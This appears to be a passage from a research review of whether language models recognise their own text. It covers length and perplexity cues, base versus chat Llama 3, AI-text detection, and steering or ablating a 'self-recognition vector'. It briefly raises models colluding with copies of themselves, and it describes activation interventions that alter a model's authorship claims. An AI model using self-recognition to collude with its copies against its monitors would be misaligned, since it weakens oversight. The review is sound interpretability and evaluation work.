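| Llama 2 13B | 1.3 / 81% / 0.25 | 0.98 / 46% / 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.83 / 25% / 0.28 | 1.2 / 70% / −0.05 |

The correlation is positive in eleven of the twelve comparisons, including some in which the chat model usually wrote less. Against the base model's CNN/DailyMail summaries, the chat model's text was longer in only a quarter of the pairs, yet it still tended to pick the longer text as its own. It evidently didn't adjust its use of length to the task or to the source of the other text.

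The model could still have self-knowledge despite this result. It had no information about who the other author was, and "I usually write at length" may be true of its outputs overall even if it is false for Wikipedia questions. A long-winded person might also disown an unusually short note of their own. But the result does mean that any knowledge the model has of how long its outputs are is coarse, at best a single general fact. A belief about AI text in general would produce the same pattern.

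### A terse model and a verbose model

A cleaner test needs two chat models with opposite habits. Suppose a terse model and a verbose model each summarise the same 100 articles. The terse model writes about 40 words and the verbose one about 80, and the verbose model's summary is longer in 90 of the 100 pairs. A researcher then shows both models the same pairs and asks each which summary it wrote. Suppose also that both models rely on length alone.

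| How the models read length | Verbose model's accuracy | Terse model's accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe that AI text is long | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Both believe that AI text is short | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Each makes one guess and sticks to it | 90% or 10% | 90% or 10% | 90%, 50% or 10% |
| Each goes by its own habit | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The verbose model would score 90% whether it relied on a belief about AI text or on knowledge of its own habits, so a researcher who tested only that model couldn't tell which it used. Ackerman and Panickssery are in this position with Llama 3. Testing the terse model would show the difference, since it would score 10% if it relied on the belief and 90% if it relied on self-knowledge.

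The two accuracies in the first row add up to 100%, as they would for any rule the two models shared, whether about length, tone or quality. If both models apply the same rule to the same pair, they choose the same text, and only one of them can have written it, so their average accuracy is 50%. An average well above 50% therefore shows that the models treated the same texts differently depending on which of them was the author, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing which cue they used.

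Both models in a pair could still guess right by luck, with a one in four chance if they guess independently. With four such pairs, the chance that all eight models guess right is 1 in 256, so a modest number of models would be enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. The test wouldn't prove that length was the cue, though, because each model might also do well by claiming whichever text was less surprising to it. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could repeat the test with the texts cut to equal length and see how far the average fell.

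Nobody in the studies described so far ran this test, but GPT-3.5 comes close to being the terse model. Its CNN/DailyMail summaries were shorter than Llama 3's in nearly every pair. In the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, its own summary was apparently also the shorter one most of the time, and before any fine-tuning its consistent choices went to the other summary more often than to its own. We would expect this from a model that believed AI text to be long, but not from one that knew its own text was short. The result is only a hint in favour of the general belief over self-knowledge, because GPT-3.5 is an old model from a different company and the imbalance could have another cause.

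Newer work points the other way, though *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next after it reads a text, not its answers about authorship. Models were less uncertain after their own text than after other models' text, even when the researchers instructed all of them to write as a pirate or as a scientist. In tests on the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, uncertainty was lowest when the model wrote and read as the ordinary assistant, slightly higher when it did both in another persona, and higher again when the two personas didn't match. So this signal partly follows the way the model is currently writing and partly reflects the style it saw most in training. The result shows that a model's internal response to text can shift along with its outputs, as the condition requires, but it leaves open whether the model would use that response when asked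 who wrote the text.

### What a simple cue can and can't support

A model can recognise its own text by length, but only when the other text tends to be longer or shorter. Length separated Llama 3's news summaries from human ones in nearly every pair, and it did the same against GPT-3.5's summaries on CNN/DailyMail. It was almost useless against GPT-4's on the same dataset. There the chat model's text was longer in 42% of pairs, so the best rule based only on which text was longer would have scored 58%.

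A simple cue therefore limits how *specific* the capability is, meaning how many other authors the model can tell itself apart from. If the chat model relies only on its tendency to write at length, it can tell itself apart only from terse writers. People usually imagine more than this when they hear that a model recognises its own writing. It also gives little support to the worry about models colluding with copies of themselves, because a model that went by length would mistake any verbose writer for a copy.

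But specificity and self-knowledge are separate matters. A model could use an elaborate set of stylistic cues without knowing that the style is its own, as the models trained to claim another model's text show. It could also know one crude fact about itself and apply it correctly. Finding that a model relied on length doesn't by itself show which of these is happening. So it seems wrong to dismiss a pass just because the cue was simple, and Ackerman and Panickssery were right to reconsider their first description of length as a way around self-knowledge. Their "might" is also about as strong as the evidence allows. The chat model read length correctly for most of the texts it wrote, but nobody has shown that it would have read length differently if it had written differently.

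One experiment could overturn even this cautious view. Because Llama 3 8B is openly available, a researcher could post-train the base model twice, once on brief answers and once on long ones, without any labels about authorship, and then show both versions the same pairs of texts. If the brief version also identified the longer texts as its own, then these models were using length only as a sign of AI writing, and the part of the chat model's score that came from length would not count as self-recognition. If the brief version chose the shorter texts, and the result held over several training runs, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

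Even the first outcome wouldn't explain the chat model's scores of 66% to 73% on texts of equal length. The model used some other cue there, and the same question applies to that cue.

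## What a base model comparison can and cannot show

Ackerman and Panickssery think that when texts were of equal length, the chat version of Llama 3 8B used its own style as the cue. It would have to learn that style in post-training, when it is trained on the kind of text it will later write. The base version had no post-training, so if this explanation is right, it should fail the test that the chat version passes.

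The base model failed to recognise its own text, and Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model probably needs exposure to such text before it can recognise it. But a base model also lacks many other things, and most of those gaps would make it fail too.

### At chance in both formats

In paired presentation, each version had to pick its own texts out from human ones of the same length. The base model could barely do this, if at all. The results for individual presentation are more detailed. They give the share of comparisons in which "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human's:

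| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Three of the chat model's four scores are very unlikely to be luck. The exception is DOLLY, where guessing would give a score at least that far from 50% more than a third of the time. The paper's p-values are consistent with about 400 comparisons per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about five points on each percentage and about seven on the difference between the chat and base models. So the chat model's advantage is clear on SAD and XSUM, borderline on CNN/DailyMail and too small to distinguish from chance on DOLLY.

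The researchers first reported higher figures for the chat model, 58% to 83%, and counted all four datasets as successes. The published paper doesn't explain why its figures are lower.

The chat model also needed the article or the instructions to recognise its summaries. Without them it scored 53.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 52.2% on DOLLY, no better than chance. But it still scored 65.6% on SAD and 62.3% on answers to questions from Quora. Those texts are about 400 tokens long and the summaries fewer than 100, so the model evidently needs more than a few sentences to recognise its writing from the text alone.

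### Surprise, familiarity and a varied style

The chat model might have passed without knowing its own style, by claiming whichever text had the lower perplexity, meaning the one that surprised it less. This strategy would have picked the right text in 99% of the SAD pairs, 80% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs, 64% of the DOLLY pairs and 54% of the XSUM pairs. But the model's choices barely followed perplexity. The correlation between the two was never above 0.16, and it usually had the wrong sign, meaning that the model leaned very slightly towards the more surprising text.

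The SAD correlation alone is weak evidence, because perplexity differed in the same direction in nearly every pair, as length did in the news summaries. But choosing by perplexity alone would have been right on 99% of the SAD pairs, and Ackerman and Panickssery report that in most comparisons the chat model did worse than this rule would have.

Later work makes their result less surprising. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) finds that perplexity identifies a model's own news summaries almost perfectly when calculated with the original prompt, but isn't consistently better than chance for Llama models without the prompt. *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests that a model's uncertainty while reading and its explicit answers depend on different mechanisms. The paper's evidence comes from a related task, in which the model had to report whether someone else had written the opening of its reply.

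Familiarity may also play a part. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might detect that its own text is slightly unusual, and claim it for that reason. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the base model was trained on the same human writing, so it should then have done just as well. This rules out familiarity as the whole explanation. But both versions might detect that the machine's text is unusual, while only the chat version has learned that it is a machine and can use this cue to identify its own text. The base version would have to guess. Its failure fits this explanation as well as it fits theirs.

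The base model may also have had a harder task, because each version was judging its own writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares human, base and post-trained continuations of the same openings, and concludes that post-training moves a model's text away from ordinary human writing. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model, Llama 3.1, best matched the style of human originals in English. If a base model's text varies as much as human text, it may have little distinctive style for the model to detect.

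To test this, the researchers showed the base model pairs of texts, one by a human and one by the chat model, and asked which an AI had written. The base model could barely tell them apart, if at all. The chat model's style is consistent, so a varied style can't be the whole explanation for the base model's failure. The researchers took this as further support for exposure. However, the test didn't ask about the base model's own writing. If the base model can't identify which of two texts an AI wrote, its failure to identify its own text may have nothing to do with self-knowledge.

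### An outsider can pass the same test

The researchers also tested a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on this question. Given one human text and one Llama text, it had to pick which came from "an AI model". It beat chance on all four datasets. It did better than Llama on SAD, about as well on CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, and worse on DOLLY.

Sonnet can't have been recognising its own style, because it hadn't written either text. So a reader can score as well as Llama did on most of these tests just by knowing how AI text differs from human text. Llama may not have passed in the same way, since Sonnet is much more capable and may have noticed things that an eight-billion-parameter model would miss. But passing a test against human text still isn't good evidence of anything more specific than an ability to spot AI text.

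This problem has become much worse since 2024. The blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, gave a series of models 100 passages, half of them human, and allowed only a one-word verdict on each. GPT-4 got 52% right. Models from the spring and summer of 2025 got between 62% and 71%, and by early 2026 the best GPT and Claude models were above 90%. (Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, paid for the model access, and its chief executive suggested the research.)

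Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found a similar rise with a larger set of models and texts. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the full collection, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. None of these models had special training for the task or examples in the prompt.

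Current models can still miss AI text that imitates a particular person. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages, most of them in the style of individual students. Asked afterwards whether a human or an AI had written each message, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Much of this was response bias. Opus answered "human" to nearly everything, though it could partly tell AI messages from human ones. Given one of each, it would have rated the AI message as more AI-like 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

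### AI style or own style

Spotting AI text no longer helps if the model has to tell its own text from another AI model's instead of a human's. Ackerman and Panickssery ran this test with texts from five other assistants. When the texts were the same length, the chat model lost all or most of its ability to pick out its own. It could still reliably tell its text only from that of its own base version, whose output sometimes degenerates.

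They consider it consistent with true self-recognition for a model to mistake other assistants' writing for its own. Companies post-train their assistants in similar ways, so the assistants probably write alike, and a model that knows its own style would still confuse it with theirs.

A sceptic would say that the chat model has learned that it is an AI and what AI text tends to look like, but nothing about its own style. It would then be able to tell its own text from human text but not from other assistants' text, which is what happened.

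These two readings both fit every result so far, but they differ on whether the assistants' texts still had differences to recognise. If the texts were indistinguishable, the failure would not be evidence about self-knowledge. But GPT-4 had some success at telling its own news summaries from other assistants', so those summaries were distinguishable, whatever cue it used.

Current assistants also differ enough for an outsider to tell them apart. Desai and colleagues asked models which lab's AI had written various stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight labs, and the models usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. The models that wrote these texts are much newer than Llama 3's rivals, so the results don't show that a better reader could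 have told the 2024 summaries apart. But they make it hard to assume that post-training always produces one shared style.

The sceptical reading therefore seems the simpler one for Llama 3 8B, although a model with a real but blurry idea of its own style would get similar scores. GPT-4 is harder for the sceptic to explain. It scored 52%, about chance, when n8programs asked it whether passages were AI-generated, yet in the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues it was clearly more confident that it had written its own summaries than that it had written human ones. If it had no idea what AI text looked like, it must have recognised its summaries some other way. But Panickssery and colleagues compared degrees of confidence, whereas n8programs counted one-word verdicts, and a strong lean towards one answer pulls accuracy on those towards 50%. GPT-4 may therefore have been better at spotting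 AI text than its score suggests.

A simple way to separate the readings would be to ask Llama's chat version both "which did you write?" and "which did an AI write?" about the same pairs. The researchers asked Sonnet and the base model the second question, but don't report asking the chat model. If the chat model answered both questions equally well when the other text was human-written, but still couldn't tell its own text from that of other assistants, there would be little reason to think it knows its own style.

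### What else a base model lacks

The exposure argument assumes that the two versions of Llama differ only in their experience of their own outputs. But post-training also teaches a model to answer questions, so a base model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to the question's subject. Laubrock, for example, asked base models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Several answered poorly, although a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones with almost perfect accuracy using the models' activations. Post-training corrected the answers, but the base models already had the knowledge, and the question had failed to elicit it.

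A base model's answer can also depend more on how the question is posed than on the text. Laubrock had the base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, classify the German chat messages. It labelled 89% of them as AI with the two answer options in one order, and none with the order reversed. Llama's base version had a similar problem when it was shown one text at a time, nearly always answering "yes". The accuracy measure corrects for a constant bias towards one answer, but it can't recover a judgement from a model whose answers hardly depend on the text.

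Chat models also have fixed answering habits. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), which tested whether models recognise their own computer code, GPT-5 didn't answer "yes" to any of 1,668 items, while Grok and Gemini answered "yes" to between 58% and 97%, depending on the benchmark. So a fixed habit doesn't by itself show that a model lacks chat training, and researchers have to account for such habits in both the base and chat versions.

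The word "you" also complicates the comparison. A chat model has learned to answer as one particular assistant, but a base model continues documents, in which "you" can be anyone. *From Simulation to Enaction* describes a view of base models as simulators that can play any character in their training data and have no particular identity of their own. When a base model is asked "Did you write this?", it predicts what some character would reply. That character may be a person who did write the text, or a student denying it. A "no" from such a character isn't a mistake about the model's authorship, because "you" referred to the character.

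One comparison does not involve asking the model a question or addressing it as "you". *From Simulation to Enaction* measured how uncertain OLMo-3 32B was about the next token while reading its own text and other models' text, using versions saved at successive stages of training. The base version showed essentially no difference between the two. A difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. It appeared in other formats after a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This supports the idea that post-training does more than teach the model to answer questions, though the comparison measures how the model responds to text, not whether it claims authorship.

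The same result makes "exposure to its own outputs" a less exact description of what post-training provides. Neither of those two stages trains the model on text it is producing at the time. The model may instead learn the style of its training examples and come to write like them. Its knowledge of that style would then accurately describe its own writing, even though it had never been trained on that writing. This could still count as knowing its own style, since different examples would have changed both the knowledge and the writing, but Ackerman and Panickssery describe a different route.

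Newer base models also complicate the comparison, because they may have been trained on a lot of AI text from the web before any post-training. n8programs suggests this is why models have improved so much at spotting it. Laubrock found that the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was already good at telling AI-written German textbook summaries from human ones. His figures imply that it would rate an AI summary as more AI-like than a human one about 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the post-trained version. Across six families of models, post-training made these judgements worse on average, with a decline in 14 of 18 comparisons.

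Laubrock's result doesn't directly contradict the Llama result, because the texts were in German and mostly came from other companies' models, and the question was about AI in general. The result also depended on the exact wording of the prompt, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. But it does show that researchers can't treat a base model's failure as a fixed baseline for measuring what post-training adds.

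Llama's base version could have failed for many reasons, so its failure supports the exposure argument only slightly. Suppose a base model has a nine in ten chance of failing such a test even if the chat model passes purely by spotting AI text. If the exposure argument is right, the base model is certain to fail, so its failure raises the odds in favour of exposure by a factor of only about 1.1. A pass would have told us much more, because it would have contradicted the exposure argument.

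### Controls that would help

Researchers could instead give the base model a pattern to continue, which base models do well. The prompt would contain several texts, each followed by the right label, "mine" or "someone else's", and then a new text without a label. The examples would show what the labels mean without relying on the word "you". If the model then passed, it had earlier failed either to assign the style to itself or to understand the question. If it stayed at chance with plenty of examples, it probably couldn't detect a difference between its own texts and others.

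Examples in the prompt seem to help with the more general question of whether a text is human or AI. GPT-4's accuracy in the n8programs test rose from 52% to 85% with four human and four AI examples in the prompt. Laubrock gave base and post-trained models up to 16 examples before each German text. Two hardly helped, but 16 reliably improved the judgements in 8 of 11 cases on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. For instance, the base version of Gemma 3 4B went from ranking the chat messages correctly about 44% of the time to about 63%. Laubrock concludes that part of the failure comes from which features the models take as signs of AI authorship, rather than from an inability to tell the texts apart.

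Labelled examples in a prompt can't show that a model knows which style is its own, because the labels tell it. The same prompt with another model's texts labelled "mine" might work equally well, as false labels did in fine-tuning. Labelled examples could show whether Llama's base version had been failing to detect the style, which the published comparison doesn't settle.

Testing whether post-training supplies knowledge of a model's own style would require holding the base model fixed and varying the post-training. Laubrock did a version of this with OLMo 2 7B. He fine-tuned the same base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgements of whether news articles were human or AI, and varied only the labels on those judgements. Some runs used correct labels, some labelled formal writing as AI regardless of who wrote it, and some used random labels. The model's answers shifted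 in the direction the labels implied. But even the correct labels improved its judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries while reversing its judgements of chat messages, where the features that mark AI news can mark a human writer.

Fewer than a tenth of the training examples were thus enough to determine what style the model associated with AI text. This helps the sceptic's case, since it suggests that post-training could easily give a model a general belief about AI style. But a test of self-knowledge has to vary how the model writes, and Laubrock varied the labels instead.

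G. came closer to that without retraining anything. He had the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B summarise 30 articles in each of 22 roles, such as a pirate, a dragon or a librarian, and then asked the model in each role whether it had written each summary. The role that had written a set of summaries was always the one most likely to claim them, and on average a role put a probability of 0.78 on having written its own text. The weights and the texts stayed the same, so only the role can explain the change in answers.

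However, a model that has just read "You are a pirate" can work out how it ought to sound from common knowledge about pirates, without any experience of its own pirate prose. The claims of authorship weren't very specific either. The pirate put a probability of 0.97 on having written the dragon's summaries, although the dragon put only 0.30 on having written the pirate's.

A stricter version would train one base model into two assistants, as in the experiment with a brief and a long-winded Llama, but give them styles that have no name and no connection with AI. One might usually open with a concrete detail and the other with a general claim. The training data would contain nothing about authorship, and both assistants would learn equally well that they are AIs. If each could reliably pick out its own text from pairs containing one text by each assistant, general knowledge about AI text couldn't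 explain it, and each must have learned something about how it writes.

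## Signals inside the model that its answers may not use

Most of the tests so far have relied on a model's answers, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the style or failed to know that the style was its own. A researcher with access to the model's activations can try to examine the two separately. If a model detects a difference between its own texts and other people's but doesn't know which are its own, its activations should differ between the two groups, but its answers should not reflect that difference.

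### A direction for "I wrote this"

Llama 3 8B processes text in 32 layers. For every token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Concepts often correspond to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly a text activates a direction. They can also add the pattern to the residual stream, or remove it, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

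Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in the chat version's activations that goes with claiming authorship. They began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had answered the yes-or-no question correctly and with high confidence. They then asked about each text again, offering a choice between answers such as "Someone else" and "Me", and balanced which answer was labeled A and which B. The model got only about 68% right in this format. The researchers kept the 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.

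For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations just before the answer, once over the model's own texts and once over the human ones. The difference between the two averages is the *self-recognition vector*. Part of it might have reflected only a preference for the letter B or the word "me", so they made a second vector from prompts that told the model to output such words, and subtracted what the two vectors had in common. When they converted the result into words, one direction favoured "my", "I" and "match", and the opposite direction favoured "their", "different" and "other".

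### Steering the model and removing the vector

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes its answer. At layers 14 to 16, adding a moderate amount of the self-recognition vector made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting the same amount made it deny writing any of them. Steering also changed answers outside multiple choice. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist at an outlet such as CNN, but with the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

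Steering could have made the model more agreeable in general, so the researchers tried it on an unrelated task, recognising a person's name. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on that task, and subtracting it had a modest effect only at high strength. But the vector does represent more than authorship. With it added, the model claimed to be Optimus Prime, the Tesla robot, and with it subtracted, the model chose "Mn" over "Me" as the abbreviation for Maine. The clean-up had evidently left some trace of the word "me" in the vector.

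Steering with a vector can change the model's answer, but the unsteered model might reach its answers some other way. To check, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the activations at layer 16 as the model answered. The share of texts it claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets, while its answers on the unrelated tasks didn't change. The model therefore normally relies on this direction when it says that it wrote something.

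That isn't quite the same as relying on it to be right. The drop from 50% to under 30% covers all texts regardless of their author, so it could be a general shift towards "no". A more relevant test removed the vector from the tokens of the texts themselves and checked whether the model became less sure of the correct answer. With one text at a time, it did so in 55.6% of trials on the continuation task and 58.1% on the Quora answers, where 50% would mean no effect. With pairs, the figures were 52.9%, which could be luck, and 55.9%. The vector thus seems to matter a great deal for claiming a text and only a little for claiming the right one. (The researchers hadn't expected a vector made from a few hundred short texts to capture every sign of the model's style.)

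They also "colored" texts by adding the vector only to the text's tokens and not to the answer. The model became more likely to claim a coloured text, and when it compared two texts, they could make it switch its choice from one to the other. The switch is especially useful evidence because the answer there is just "1" or "2", so the vector can't have worked by favouring a word that means "me". It seems to have marked one text as the model's own, which is about as direct evidence of assignment as any of these experiments gives. However, the researchers supplied the mark, so the result shows how an assignment could affect the answer, not whether the model normally makes it correctly.

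### Active in both versions, linked to the answer in one

The texts that activate the vector most strongly without intervention are cheerful and conversational, such as a passage about showing people you care by donating socks. The texts with the lowest activation are rude or technical. Post-training encourages or discourages these qualities in AI assistants generally, so the vector could just as easily be tracking the style of AI assistants as this model's own style.

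The comparison between the chat and base versions matters most for the two-part requirement. In both versions, texts labelled as self-written activated the layer-16 vector slightly more on average than human texts did, but the activation correlated with the model's answer only in the chat version. There, the more strongly a text activated the vector, the more probability the model put on having written it, and this held for both its own texts and human texts.

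Ackerman and Panickssery describe a two-stage process. Early layers, especially layers 4 to 6, respond to characteristics of the text, even without a question and even in the base model. Between layers 14 and 16, the chat model, but not the base model, uses this information to decide whether the text is its own. If that is right, the base model detects these characteristics without assigning the text to itself, and the two steps that self-recognition requires happen in different parts of the network.

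The correlations behind this account are small, though. On the continuation task, they were 0.108 for the model's own texts and −0.125 for the human ones, the second being negative because it compares activation with the probability of *denying* authorship. Each accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the answers. The p-values are consistent with about 550 texts, which would give each correlation a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The base model could therefore have a real but weaker correlation that the test missed.

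The paper also prints the correlation for the model's own Quora answers as −0.141. This would mean that the model was less likely to claim a text that activated the vector more, which contradicts the sentence that reports the figure. The minus sign may be a misprint, or the figure may belong to the human texts, where the account predicts a negative correlation. In the second case, the paper gives the correlation for the model's own texts on only one dataset.

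The versions differ more clearly at the last token before the answer. There the correlation rises steeply between layers 14 and 16 and stays high, but only in the chat model, and only when the prompt marks the user's and the assistant's turns. However, the researchers built the vector from activations at this same point, when the model was about to answer "me" or "someone else". The vector may be little more than an early form of the answer by then, so we would expect the two to correlate.

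### Why the vector is imperfect evidence

The way the researchers chose the 290 pairs makes it hard to tell what the vector represents. In every pair, the model correctly labeled one text as its own and the other as not its own, so its answers always matched the true authorship. The vector could therefore represent certain features of the text, the model's upcoming answer that the text is its own, or a mixture of the two. Selecting correct answers makes sense for finding a direction that controls the answer, but it can't separate detecting a style from assigning that style to oneself.

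The model's mistakes would help separate detecting its style from assigning that style to itself. A researcher could take only texts that the model denied having written, and compare the activations for those it had written with the activations for those it hadn't. The model's answer would be the same in both groups, so any difference would reflect detection alone. Comparing human texts that the model claimed with human texts that it denied would isolate assignment. If the two comparisons gave clearly different activation directions, and the base model had only the first, the case for two separate steps would be much stronger.

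In the base model's test, the Quora answers that counted as self-written came from the chat version, and Ackerman and Panickssery mention no separate set written by the base version. The base model was therefore apparently reading another model's writing. It would have been wrong to claim those texts, so not connecting the signal to a claim of authorship isn't clearly a failure. The result does suggest that a model can detect the difference between assistant prose and human prose before any post-training has turned it into an assistant.

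### Reading the text and using what was read

Better evidence for two steps comes from testing whether models can tell if a human or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock asked models this question and compared their answers with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read the same information from the models' activations. Given one human and one AI text, a typical probe ranked them correctly about 83% of the time for German chat messages, 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance and sometimes far below it. For example, the post-trained Qwen3 8B's answers ranked the newspaper texts correctly only 24% of the time.

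Laubrock then tested whether fine-tuning changed how the model read the text or how it answered questions about it. He used Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after fine-tuning. The base version ranked the textbook summaries correctly 62% of the time and the fine-tuned version 49%. When he replaced the base version's activations for the text with the fine-tuned version's halfway through the network, the score stayed at 62%. When he instead replaced the activations for the question and answer prompt that followed the text, the score fell to 38%.

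At that depth, the two versions differed in how they drew on the text when processing the question, but barely in how they represented the text. A second model, OLMo 2 7B, gave the same result. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the activations for the text carried part of the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery describe this kind of division, and replacing activations finds it more directly than a weak correlation does. But the question was about AI in general, so the second step was deciding what marks a text as AI-written. Nobody has run the same experiment with "did you write this?".

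### Pushing the hidden signal into the answer

If a model has information about authorship that its answers don't reflect, it should be possible to extract that information and use it to change the answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Cognitive Surgery* (also known as *From Implicit to Explicit*). They start from the observation that models are good at recognizing their own writing in a pair of texts but bad at recognizing it in a single text. They explain this by "implicit territorial awareness", a latent ability to distinguish one's own text that doesn't reach the output.

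The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. They cite the base version of Llama 3 8B as evidence that models fail on single texts, but the chat version beat chance on three of the four datasets in the same experiment. Response bias may also explain part of the gap, since it can hide a model's ability to tell texts apart when it sees only one at a time.

Zhou and colleagues locate the failure in the last step of the computation, where the model converts its final list of numbers, *h*, into a probability for every possible next token:

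P = softmax(Wh + b).

W and b are fixed weights that give each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The full set of probabilities can preserve nearly everything in *h*, because *h* contains a few thousand numbers, the vocabulary has more than a hundred thousand tokens, and softmax discards only a constant added to all the scores. The paper's claim that converting *h* into probabilities unavoidably loses information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Looking only at "yes" and "no" does lose information, so the failure lies in how the model sets the scores of those two words.

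Their method has four steps:

1. They show the model many texts one at a time, some its own and some by another author, each with the question about authorship, and record *h* at the last token.
2. For each group, they find the 64 directions that best describe its recorded activations. They call the space these directions span the group's "territory".
3. For a new text, they measure how much of *h* lies in each territory. If more of it lies in the model's own territory, they classify the text as the model's own.
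4. They add a large multiple of the direction for the corresponding answer to *h*, so that the model outputs that answer.

They tested this on answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The table shows accuracy on single texts, in per cent, before and after the treatment. Each column heading names the other author. The DeepSeek model is a small one built on Qwen3 8B.

| Model asked | Human | ChatGPT | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | Average |
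|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2 → 99.5 | 32.9 → 94.3 | – | 31.9 → 65.7 | 46.7 → 73.5 | 39.4 → 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 → 67.3 | 50.0 → 76.1 | 49.7 → 63.5 | – | 50.0 → 60.0 | 48.7 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.6 → 98.3 | 38.2 → 95.0 | 45.4 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 72.5 | – | 48.8 → 88.0 |

The improvements are large, but they measure the third step. By then the method has decided who wrote the text, using territories that the researchers built from labelled examples. The fourth step makes the model repeat that decision, and Zhou and colleagues found that above a certain strength, adding more of the answer's direction barely changed accuracy. As in fine-tuning, false labels would presumably have worked just as well. The experiment shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the authors, but the labels determine which author is which.

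Some of the scores *before* treatment may be better evidence about the model itself. Qwen was right about only 32.9% of texts when the other author was ChatGPT. If half of the texts were its own and it always answered "yes" or "no", it claimed ChatGPT's texts about 34 percentage points more often than its own. Qwen would then be detecting a difference between the texts but attributing them to the wrong authors. This would be visible in its ordinary answers, so it doesn't fit the idea of an awareness that stays hidden. But Zhou and colleagues scored the model's actual output, so replies that were neither "yes" nor "no" could also have lowered the figure.

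### A classifier that reads the model's activations

*LLM Self-Recognition*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does not use the model's answers. It describes experiments on ordinary model output and on output that the researchers had marked. Only the experiments on ordinary output are relevant to whether models naturally recognise their own writing.

In the first experiment, four small chat models summarised 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences. Each model then read its own summaries and the human ones, and the researchers averaged its activations at a middle layer over all tokens. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of these averages to separate the two sources, and tested it on the rest. They compared the classifier with a rule that treats the text with lower perplexity as the model's own. The scores below give the chance that each method rates one of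 the model's summaries as more likely to be its own than a human one. Guessing would score 50%. "Prompt" refers to the article and the instructions.

| Model | Classifier, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Classifier, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
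| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

Unlike perplexity, the classifier loses little accuracy when the prompt is missing. Without the prompt, perplexity is even misleading for Ministral, which assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own, perhaps because they were in its training data. Length doesn't explain the classifier's success. When the researchers put all the text in lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the tenth of pairs closest in length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

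A classifier can use a model's activations to identify the model's own summaries almost perfectly, even when the model has only a billion parameters. It is less clear that the model itself does anything to identify them. Activations represent the text the model is reading, so if two sets of texts use different words, a classifier can find that difference in the activations whether or not the model uses it. The classifier's scores were nearly the same at every layer after the first, and even the weakest layer was at most about 2.4 percentage points behind the best.

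Laubrock's comparison supports this reading. On his chat messages, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs, without a language model, ranked the texts correctly 89% of the time. A probe on the model's representation of the words before any layer had processed them got 85%, about the same as the 83% typical of probes deeper in the network. Counting words doesn't amount to recognising an author, so a probe that does no better than word counts is weak evidence that the model has detected anything, in the sense of picking out a difference for its own use.

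The signal is also only partly specific to the model. *LLM Self-Recognition* tested the classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries on text by other models. It labeled Ministral's text as machine-written 98.7% of the time, slightly more often than Llama's own (98.0%). If the classifier's verdict counted as Llama's, Llama would be misidentifying nearly all of Ministral's text as its own. The classifier trained on Ministral was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's text to between 77% and 81% on the Llama models' text. The paper attributes the drop to traces specific to each model, which is fair for Ministral, but even there most of what the classifier learned separates AI text from human text in general.

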